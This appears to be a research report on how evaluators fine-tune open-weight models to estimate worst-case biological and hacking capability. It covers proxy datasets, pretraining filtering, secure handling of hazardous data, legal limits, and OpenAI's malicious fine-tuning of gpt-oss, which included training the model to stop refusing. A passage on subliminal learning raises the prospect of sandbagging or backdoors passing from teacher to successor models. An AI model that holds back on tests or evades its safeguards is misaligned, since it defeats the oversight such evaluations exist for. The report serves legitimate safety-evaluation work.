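Researchers disagree about how this works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns the same shift from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect without LoRA, which counts against this explanation. In their Pythia models, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. Random lists with the same frequencies preserved 40 to 92% of the effect, but only 5 to 36% in another model family.

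Picking up a teacher's fondness for cats wouldn't affect a capability estimate, and there is less evidence that abilities transfer this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions work in which students did pick up a capability, but it was predicting the outputs of a small random network, which is very different from virology. The paper also mentions backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. These could matter when an earlier model teaches its successor, since the two may be closely related. If the earlier model tended to sandbag, or hold back, on certain tests, the new one might learn to do the same from demonstrations that look good. These experiments didn't test that possibility, and many of Tang and colleagues' models had only 160 million parameters. Still, an evaluator who suspects sandbagging has some reason to prefer a teacher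 from a different model family.

### Why evaluators might use a stronger teacher anyway

If an evaluator wants to know what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, the estimate should include any ability the model gains from a stronger model's demonstrations, because the criminal can also pay for access to a stronger model and train on its answers. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues listed malicious users among the people who might imitate a commercial model. An evaluator who refuses to use a stronger model's demonstrations would therefore underestimate the risk.

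Someone with access to the stronger model might still want to use the weaker one, because the company that runs the stronger model can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban customers, while nobody can supervise a model on a private computer. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, from January 2026, reports that training an open model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded model can close about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

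The resulting estimate depends on both the student and the teacher, so it goes out of date when a better teacher appears. A model that was safe to release when the best available teacher scored 60% on a test may be less safe a year later, when a better teacher is available. Evaluators should name the teacher in their reports, and developers of open-weight models need to allow for better teachers, since they can't recall the weights after release.

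Commercial models used as teachers refuse many hazardous requests, and if the evaluator drops the refused prompts, the training data will have gaps where the test is most important. A partial or deliberately vague answer is worse than a refusal, because SFT will train the student to be vague too. A developer can use its own helpful-only model as the teacher, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission. A company whose strongest model is the one under test has no stronger teacher of its own.

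Contracts are another obstacle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the companies' models to build competing ones. An evaluator who trains a model only to test it isn't building a competitor, but getting written permission first would be sensible.

Attackers won't ask for permission to train on a model's outputs, and the terms of service may not stop large companies either. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If the accusation is right, an evaluator who follows the terms may have far fewer examples, from a weaker teacher model, than some of the organisations whose abilities the test is meant to match.

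## Must the training data itself be hazardous?

An evaluator whose teacher model refuses hazardous requests could train the model being tested on a safer proxy task. For example, to prepare it for a test on dangerous laboratory work, the evaluator could train it to find faults in thousands of ordinary protocols. This should help if the model was handling problems badly, but may not if it knows too little about the dangerous subject.

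### Skill and knowledge

Harmless training data may be enough, because much of the work in a hazardous project is ordinary. Whether an experiment with baker's yeast or a pathogen fails, the researcher compares the result with what should have happened, works out which steps could explain the difference, and checks the most likely one first. Planning a long project and using software are just as general. A language model may also have learned the dangerous subject during its initial training, so fine-tuning may only need to improve how it works through problems. Some of the earlier experiments support this view. Password-locked models trained on algebra recovered their ability in geometry, and a small model trained on cryptography puzzles got better at other security challenges.

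But some tasks depend on a particular fact. Suppose a procedure fails above a certain temperature, and only people who have worked with the material know this. A model with excellent troubleshooting skills would list temperature among a dozen possible causes but have no basis for ranking it first. Harmless training data can't supply this fact, because including it would make the data hazardous. Unwritten technique may partly transfer. A technician who can tell when one kind of cell is unhealthy will probably learn to judge another kind faster than a novice would, but will still make mistakes at first.

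Success after proxy training is therefore easier to interpret than failure. If a model trained only on harmless protocols passes a hazardous test, the training can't have given it the hazardous knowledge, so the model must have had it already or worked it out. If the model fails, it may lack the knowledge, or the proxy may have been poor.

### Questions near the hazard

The best-known attempt to get close to hazardous knowledge without publishing it is a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a public measure of what models know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because developers kept their own tests private. Publishing dangerous questions and answers would have helped attackers, so they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on nearby subjects.

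The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to something hazardous, a neighbour of it or a component of it. If the hazard were opening a particular safe, a precursor question might be about how combination locks work, a neighbour question about a similar lock on a school locker, and a component question about a single part of the safe's mechanism. Li and colleagues left out textbook knowledge and the most dangerous details.

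Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls. The project cost over $200,000, or about $50 per question.

To test whether the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Two language models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers trained the models to "unlearn" the subject, which lowered scores on both sets.

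This is good evidence that the public questions can substitute for the private ones in a test, at least for those two models, but weaker evidence that they can do so in training. A model trained on a wide range of biology texts will tend to know the answers to both sets, but teaching it the public answers might not teach it the private ones. The unlearning result doesn't resolve this either, because the method was so imprecise that it also damaged the models' knowledge of introductory virology.

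WMDP also tests only knowledge, so a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon.

### Errors in ordinary protocols

ProtocolQA tests skill. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the questions are based on published laboratory protocols with individual steps changed or left out. The model reads about a disappointing result and has to work out which step to correct. In the pond-water case, a question might describe readings that are all too high by the same amount, and the answer would be to calibrate the meter first.

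A newer version, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who wrote them had to introduce an error that would clearly ruin the result, such as a wrong incubation temperature, which rules out harmless changes. The protocols are longer than before, and the model may name only one error, since models otherwise tend to suggest several. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a related test that also includes natural mistakes, which training on planted errors may not prepare a model for. Experts found the natural mistakes in protocols written by student teams for a biology competition.

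Anyone can write questions about ordinary protocols without handling dangerous material, so they would make convenient training data. It is less clear how well performance on them predicts performance on hazardous work. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA, although other models had already outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in format and used different groups of experts, but it suggests that a model's skill with ordinary protocols may not match its skill with dangerous ones.

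### Models that never learned the subject

Experiments on password-locked models can't show whether harmless training makes up for missing knowledge, because these models contain the knowledge but are trained not to reveal it. A better test uses a model whose developers removed a subject from its pretraining data, the text used in its initial training. Such a model should have the same general skills as other models but lack knowledge of the subject.

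O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 papers on biology that might be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filter must therefore have removed a lot of harmless biology too. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology part of WMDP, where they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

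The researchers then tried to restore the missing ability by training on Wikipedia articles. This made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly restored the scores of models that had learned the subject and then been through circuit-breaking. Harmless text could therefore bring back suppressed knowledge but couldn't replace knowledge the model had never had. However, Wikipedia articles are a poor proxy for laboratory work, so the experiment doesn't show how much harmless troubleshooting examples would have helped.

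Training on the removed subject was more effective, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had a suitable dataset could undo the filtering for less than $100 in computing costs.

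Filtering offered little protection when the information was in the prompt, because filtered models could still use it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of the papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. But the questions were meant to be trivial for any non-expert who had the abstract, so they mostly tested reading. Real troubleshooting may require a model to find the right document and notice what the document leaves out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts search their own field better than novices do, but they knew of no direct test of whether large models show the same difference.

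Proxy scores can also rise without a model learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false versions of the papers, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later, but scores often went up. False statements can't have taught the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers had removed many of the easily guessed questions, but some shortcuts apparently remained. Harmless training on biology could raise a score in the same way, so evaluators should also test with questions that require written answers.

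These models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and the tests mainly measured factual knowledge. Filtering may affect larger models more. *DETER* (2026) cites another recent study in which filtering out individual tokens was more effective for larger models.

### Biological models

Some models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left a group of organisms out of its training data for safety reasons. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with the weights could recover the missing abilities. In one test, the model ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

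Evo 2 scored 0.034 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on sequences from the excluded group raised the score to 0.164, close to that of a different model trained without such a filter. A probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal activity, reached 0.159 without any change to the model's weights. Evo 2 had therefore learned something relevant from the permitted data that its ordinary output did not show.

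Wei and colleagues had to fit the probe to measurements from the excluded group, though, and some of its success came from those measurements. A probe fitted to an ordinary language model not trained on genetic sequences still reached a correlation of about 0.10. Even the best correlations in this test were low, and the researchers don't consider the recovered ability a real-world threat.

The study also measured how far fine-tuning carried over to organisms missing from the new training data. After training on close relatives of these organisms, the model quickly learned to predict their sequences as well as it predicted ordinary permitted data. With more distant relatives, its predictions improved by about 20% in one case and not significantly in the other. This is a problem for anyone designing a proxy, because the data most likely to transfer may be almost as sensitive as the data it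 replaces.

Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model from scratch. They then fine-tuned both versions to predict the effects of mutations, using harmless proteins either alone or mixed with proteins from the excluded group. The harmless set provided a good proxy task because only the proteins differed.

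| Data used to fine-tune the filtered model | Gap closed on the main test | Gap closed on less similar proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proteins only | 63% | 33% |
| Harmless and excluded proteins | 82% | 51% |

The gap here is the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores before either had this extra training. Training the filtered model on harmless data closed most of this gap on the main test. But the unfiltered model also improved when it trained on the harmless proteins. After both models had the same training, the filtered one still trailed by 0.09 in correlation, compared with about 0.12 at the start. The proxy task mostly improved both models' predictions in general and removed only a small part of the filtered model's disadvantage.

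Further pretraining on the excluded sequences themselves removed almost all of the disadvantage. For the largest, 3-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a durable safeguard, while both biological studies emphasise how easily it fails. The amounts of computing involved are similar, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as durable. The breadth of the filter may also matter. Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole field of science protects a model better than removing a niche topic, because the model can then infer less of what is missing from related material.

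### Choosing data for a filtered model

Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data and wants to know whether publishing the weights is safe. If an evaluator fine-tunes the model on hazardous papers and its score rises, the papers may have supplied the knowledge that the filter removed. In that case, the score would overstate what the released model can do on its own, but it might be a fair estimate of what an adversary with the same papers could do with it. Fine-tuning only on harmless data may underestimate what that adversary could do.

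The choice therefore depends on what data an attacker could obtain. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good data could be a serious obstacle, possibly requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. A hazardous dataset could be harder to build than WMDP, which was fairly harmless. The obstacle is much smaller for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether a lack of access to data would hold attackers back in general.

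An adversary with the right documents could put them in the prompt instead of training on them, and evaluators should test this too. But a person who can find the documents could read them without the model's help, so the model adds danger only if it can explain or combine them better than that person could.

Evaluators can handle the uncertainty by fine-tuning separate copies of the model and reporting all the results. Suppose a filtered model scores 20% on a restricted test, 30% after training on harmless protocols, and 50% when the prompt also contains reference documents. A copy trained on hazardous data scores 55%. The first 10 points probably come from better general skills, and the next 20 depend on information that the adversary would have to find. If the copy trained on hazardous data had scored only 31%, the evaluator would have some reason to rely on harmless training data for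 similar models later.

This comparison still requires some hazardous training data, but a hazardous test can be useful even when the training data is harmless. An evaluator could keep a small set of sensitive test items, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 private questions, and use it to check whether harmless training improves performance on the real subject. This set would be much smaller than a training set, and only a few people would need to see it.

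Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no standard procedures for testing how open-weight models behave after someone has tampered with them. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Test results can change with the training data and settings. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data, and how much data that would take.

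## How is hazardous training data kept safe?

To test whether harmless training data is good enough, an evaluator has to compare it with hazardous data, and so has to hold some. If that data leaks, nobody can recall it, and anyone with an open-weight model can train the model on it. Biosecurity researchers have published detailed proposals for protecting such data, based partly on how health researchers handle patient records. AI developers have published very little about how they protect the data they use for elicitation fine-tuning.

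### Deciding whether to create the data

True information is called an information hazard when spreading it could help someone do harm. A collection of facts can be an information hazard even if every fact in it is public. Suppose a locksmith's website explains how a certain lock works, a builder's photograph shows which doors have it, and a job advert gives the night guard's hours. Together, these facts make up most of a burglary plan. An expert who writes a demonstration also gathers scattered facts, puts the steps in order, and leaves out published accounts that don't work. Under a 2009 US executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not.

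Scattering the facts across many training examples doesn't necessarily remove the hazard, because the model may combine them. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces spread through their training data. A reviewer who approves each example separately could therefore miss what the model learns from the examples together.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* adds a second concern, attention hazards, which arise when people learn where to look for something dangerous. Readers of an advert for specialists in one obscure procedure might learn that a large AI company considers the procedure dangerous, even if the dataset never leaks.

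Sometimes the evaluator shouldn't create the data. If a developer already applies its strictest safeguards to a model, creating a hazardous dataset to confirm that the model is dangerous adds risk without changing any decision. The evaluation result matters more before an open-weight release, because the release can't be undone.

### Choosing authors and dividing the work

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) identifies insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring. Specialists who write demonstrations will remember what they wrote, whatever happens to the files, but they knew most of it beforehand. Reviewers, editors and engineers learn the most from a hazardous dataset because they see everyone's contributions, so an evaluator should vet them at least as carefully as the specialists.

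An evaluator can check a few dozen people individually, but this is much harder for a large data contractor like Mercor. Contractors have also been careless with ordinary commercial data. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential material about its work for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. An evaluator that sends hazardous work to a contractor relies on the contractor's security practices as well as its own.

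*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, proposes similar vetting for model users. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get some answers that other users can't. Models would refuse requests for the most restricted content from everyone except researchers checking whether developers had filtered it out of the pretraining data. Systems that verify users through their institutions already exist in neighbouring fields, but nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity.

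Splitting the work limits how much any one person sees. One specialist could write the first stage of a procedure and another the second, and a single editor could combine them. But people who see only part of a procedure are worse at checking it. The second specialist may assume a result that the first stage doesn't produce, and only the editor could notice. Splitting probably suits separate questions and answers better than long demonstrations, which must show how one step leads to the next.

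### Five levels of access

Under US guidance on federally funded research, data repositories should match their security to the sensitivity of the data they hold, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). That leaves repositories to decide what counts as sensitive. For data about viruses, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data, with stricter controls at each level.

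| Level | Typical data | Condition for access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Measurements linking animal viruses to traits such as the range of species they infect | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
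| 3 | Measurements linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use | Isolated computing, decoy records |
| 4 | Data on variants with more dangerous traits than known natural ones | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

The scheme assumes that leaving data out of training makes a model less capable, as it did in the filtering experiments on language and protein models. ESM3, another protein model, did noticeably worse on virus tests after its developers excluded viral proteins.

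For the upper two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work in a trusted research environment, where they submit programs to run on the data but never receive a copy of it. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. An evaluator who wanted to fine-tune a model on restricted data would apply with a stated purpose and sign an agreement limiting how the data may be used. The training program would run on machines that accept no connections from the internet, and the system would record each job. A person would check the results before releasing them, and might release the test scores but not the model's answers. The operator would refuse to release the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data.

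This works for statistics on patient records, but large AI training runs need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these runs might require special clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company. To test an unreleased model, either the developer would have to bring its secret weights to the facility that holds the data, or the facility would have to hand over the data, so one of them would have to trust the other's security.

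Some of the safeguards are also immature. Hidden marks can disappear when someone edits the data, and automatic alerts need a good record of normal behaviour to avoid constant false alarms. Decoys are fake records, each containing a subtle biological impossibility, that expose anyone who opens them. The evaluator would have to remove them before training, or the model would learn something false.

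Download limits work well for large collections of sequences but badly for expert demonstrations, because a hundred demonstrations of 5,000 words each come to about three megabytes, which fits in an email attachment. It is also unclear which level of the scheme demonstrations would belong to, since its examples are nearly all sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, while an evaluator of a language model mostly holds written explanations.

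The proposal covers only new data, so it wouldn't remove the many viral sequences already online. It would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast page featuring one of the researchers behind the proposal. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares to the handling of sensitive health records.

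Some object that controls could slow urgent research, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the scheme to the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but somebody would still have to declare the outbreak significant, and open data may help most in the first weeks. Bloomfield's group also wants guaranteed response times and a right of appeal, because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary.

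If the scheme worked, it could make open-weight models safer to release, because attackers would find it harder to get data for fine-tuning them. It is still a proposal, and its designers describe the levels as hypotheses to test. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, so the measurements at levels 2 to 4 may matter less than the scheme assumes.

### Weights, transcripts and graders

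A model trained on hazardous data can be more dangerous than the data itself because it can answer follow-up questions and apply what it learned to problems the experts never wrote about. It may also repeat passages word for word. The evaluator therefore has to protect the trained weights at least as well as the experts' demonstrations.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so with this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out unnoticed. The limit gives less protection when an evaluator has fine-tuned an open-weight model with LoRA, because the thief needs only the trained add-on, which may be less than a gigabyte, and can download the rest.

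Test transcripts need the same protection as the training data. An evaluator may have the trained model attempt each task hundreds of times, and the best attempts could be better than anything the experts wrote. Even failed attempts can be useful to an attacker if they come with a grader's comments on what went wrong. Engineers who usually keep test logs on shared systems may not think of these transcripts as hazardous.

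A grader can reveal the answer even if it contains no demonstrations. A detailed rubric awards points for separate parts of an answer, so an attacker can work out each part separately. Similarly, a four-digit combination lock may take up to 10,000 attempts to open if each attempt shows only whether the lock opened, but at most ten if each attempt shows which digits are right. An attacker who stole an automatic grader could also use it to train a model with RL, without needing any demonstrations.

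### Keeping or deleting the data

To remove the hazard, the evaluator has to delete both the training data and the trained model. Most of the hazard remains if the trained model is kept, and anyone who has the data and the original weights can repeat the training, often cheaply. The evaluator also has to delete the transcripts, the grader, the intermediate versions that training software saves automatically, and any backups. Contractors and reviewers may have copies too.

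An evaluator who deletes all the hazardous training data can't use it to test the next model and will have to pay specialists to write it again. Outsiders also can't check the result. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep a single encrypted copy offline, require two people to open it, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it longer. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a later reviewer can use it to confirm that the dataset is the one originally used.

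No major developer seems to have said publicly how long it keeps hazardous fine-tuning data, how many people can open it, or whether anyone has misused that access. Some may have strict internal rules, but outsiders can't tell.

### What the law forbids

Some datasets are illegal to hold, however well they are secured. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government documents. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the courts never settled how far the law reaches.

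A developer that hired physicists to write realistic nuclear demonstrations could be restricted by the same law. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it used only unclassified information and acknowledged that this limited its assessment of some steps in weapons development. Anthropic arranged for specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test a Claude model in a classified setting. Government specialists can use knowledge that the developer may not be allowed to see, but the developer may learn only their conclusions.

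Export controls affect who can work on the data and where. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technical information, and showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an American company might need a licence before a foreign engineer in its own office could open a specialist's unpublished explanation of how to operate some controlled equipment. The rules generally exempt published information, so a dataset drawn from journals raises fewer problems than one based on specialists' private knowledge. This is one reason WMDP had a legal review.

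Possessing child sexual abuse material is itself an offence, and the UK government acknowledged in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) that this kept developers from confirming that their safeguards worked. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, rose from 199 to 426 in a year, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

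The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they have authorised. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

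The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect a tester until ministers have made regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. There is no public sign that ministers have made the regulations, so the scheme doesn't appear to be operating yet.

It is also unclear whether the scheme will cover elicitation fine-tuning. The Act refers to activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing, which might include training a model first, but the regulations or the conditions could be narrower. This matters because the Act also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a tool for producing this material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool includes programs and electronic information, so it would probably cover the weights of a model an evaluator had fine-tuned for such a test. Authorised testers could have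 a defence to this offence too. It had not come into force in the version of the Act available in August 2026.

### Who should be able to check the data?

If a developer reports a model's score on a hazardous test after fine-tuning, outsiders can't rule out under-elicitation or contamination without knowing something about the training data. Publishing the data would let other researchers check for both problems and repeat the experiment. But it would also give attackers a tested training set, and future models might be pretrained on the data if it is collected from the web, which would spoil the test.

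The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological evaluations by who should see it. Developers would publish the general method, the main results, the study's limitations and a harmless example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. They would share fuller methods and threat models only with trusted parties, such as government agencies and other developers. The Forum would keep a third category even from most trusted parties. This category includes the specific data used to make a model better at a biology test, which covers the data used in elicitation fine-tuning.

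The Forum cites commercial confidentiality as well as the risk of misuse as reasons for this secrecy. Outsiders can't tell which reason lies behind a developer's decision to withhold something, and some of the withheld information may be harmless. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' reports often omit how much pretraining data was filtered out and how much computing power the filtering used. Those figures would hardly help an attacker, but without them researchers can't work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

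Experts disagree more about publishing elicitation methods than about publishing the data. The Forum lists the details of fine-tuning and other enhancements as information to share only with trusted parties, but notes that many experts wanted developers to publish them. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model could use tools.

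Some experts also want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reason that such a test has found no danger to reveal, while the public has a strong interest in checking the claim. This reasoning applies better to the method and scores than to the training data, because a dataset that failed to make this year's model dangerous might succeed with next year's.

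A developer could publish the composition of a dataset without its contents. For example, it might report that 14 virologists wrote 300 demonstrations, that independent reviewers rejected 90 of them, and that none of the remaining 210 shared a source with the test. It could also report the model's scores after training on a tenth, half and all of the data, so that readers could see whether the scores were still rising. Readers would still have to trust the developer about the quality of the demonstrations.

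An outside reviewer bound to secrecy can check the training data's quality directly. METR did this in part when it reviewed OpenAI's test of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement. The reviewer needn't read everything, because if 5% of the demonstrations were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong one about 95% of the time. However, the reviewer would need enough expertise to recognise the error and should draw the sample without the developer's help.

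Independent reviewers also need some freedom to publish. If the developer can veto their conclusions, readers can't tell whether a favourable review is complete. An agreement could let the developer remove hazardous details but not the overall verdict, and require the published review to state how much the developer removed. Governments could also do some of the reviewing, since their specialists may already have the necessary clearances.

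The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share sensitive information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Under the Forum's guidelines, though, one company would generally not give another its hazardous training data. This limits the number of copies, but it also means several companies may each pay specialists to write much the same dangerous material, and each of those datasets could leak.

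## How did OpenAI assemble the data for its worst-case test of gpt-oss?

Developers keep their hazardous training data private and seldom disclose even what kinds of examples it contains. OpenAI has given the fullest public account. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and listed the biology data source by source. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights.

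In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High", OpenAI's label for a capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. It also asked whether releasing the model would noticeably improve on the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below that level, so it used o3 as the main comparison.

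### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, the ability to collect training data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI used its own best RL methods, the ones it uses for its reasoning models. Few attackers could match those methods, so they probably raised the estimate of the danger, though the data may have lowered it. The attacker's assumed budget covers only computing, and Wallace and colleagues give no figure for what the attacker might spend on specialists.

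OpenAI's researchers note that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The test can still bear on whether a model helps novices, because a novice could use a model that someone more skilled had trained. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, but that a single tampered copy can then spread to many people.

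The scenario also sets an upper limit on the actor's resources. OpenAI didn't ask its reviewers to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, an example given by METR (2025), which reviewed the test.

### The biology data

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities on tests such as GPQA. OpenAI then used RL to maximise the model's ability in biology, letting it search the web as it worked. Many existing tests appear in the training data, probably because they come with the answer keys that RL needs.

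| Source | What it contained | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | Biology questions from GPQA, biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, cloning problems from LAB-Bench, and BioLP-bench, a test of understanding lab protocols | Yes, by downloading them |
| OpenAI's internal sets | A biology translation set and multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry | Only by writing something similar |
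| Work with Gryphon Scientific | Brainstorming tasks on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down | Only by hiring specialists |
| Synthetic protocols | Protocols from the internet into which o3 had inserted errors | Yes, with access to a capable model |
| Browsing data | Tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent | Only by building something similar |

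The last column is an inference from the nature of each source, since Wallace and colleagues don't grade the sources this way. They also mixed in the data that had stopped the model from refusing requests. They don't report how many examples came from each source, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the training data was Gryphon material.

Much of this data is harmless, or at least public. WMDP's questions cover topics close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most dangerous material, and a question about naming an organic molecule could come from a chemistry exam. The tests were similar, and the ordinary gpt-oss refused often on only one of the four main biology tests. OpenAI's worst-case test therefore relied heavily on proxy tasks for both training and measuring the result.

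OpenAI included browsing data because it had found with earlier models that web access substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. Training a model to search better helps it find facts it never learned, though this training doesn't add biological knowledge to its weights.

OpenAI built the synthetic protocols because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. Because the location of each error was already known, o3's own debugging skill didn't limit what gpt-oss could learn, as it might have in distillation.

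### What the biology training achieved

The fine-tuned model did well on written questions about biology and badly at debugging protocols.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Roughly level |
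| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 42% at the median, 54% at the 80th percentile | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, on experts' unpublished protocols | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below | Below |

Published accounts differ on whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on the tacit-knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored one point above o3 on this test but trailed o3 on the other three. OpenAI ranks o3 first on this test in the model card, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and warn that the model card's figures, which come from the released version, aren't exactly comparable. A gap of about a point in either direction hardly matters for the decision to release.

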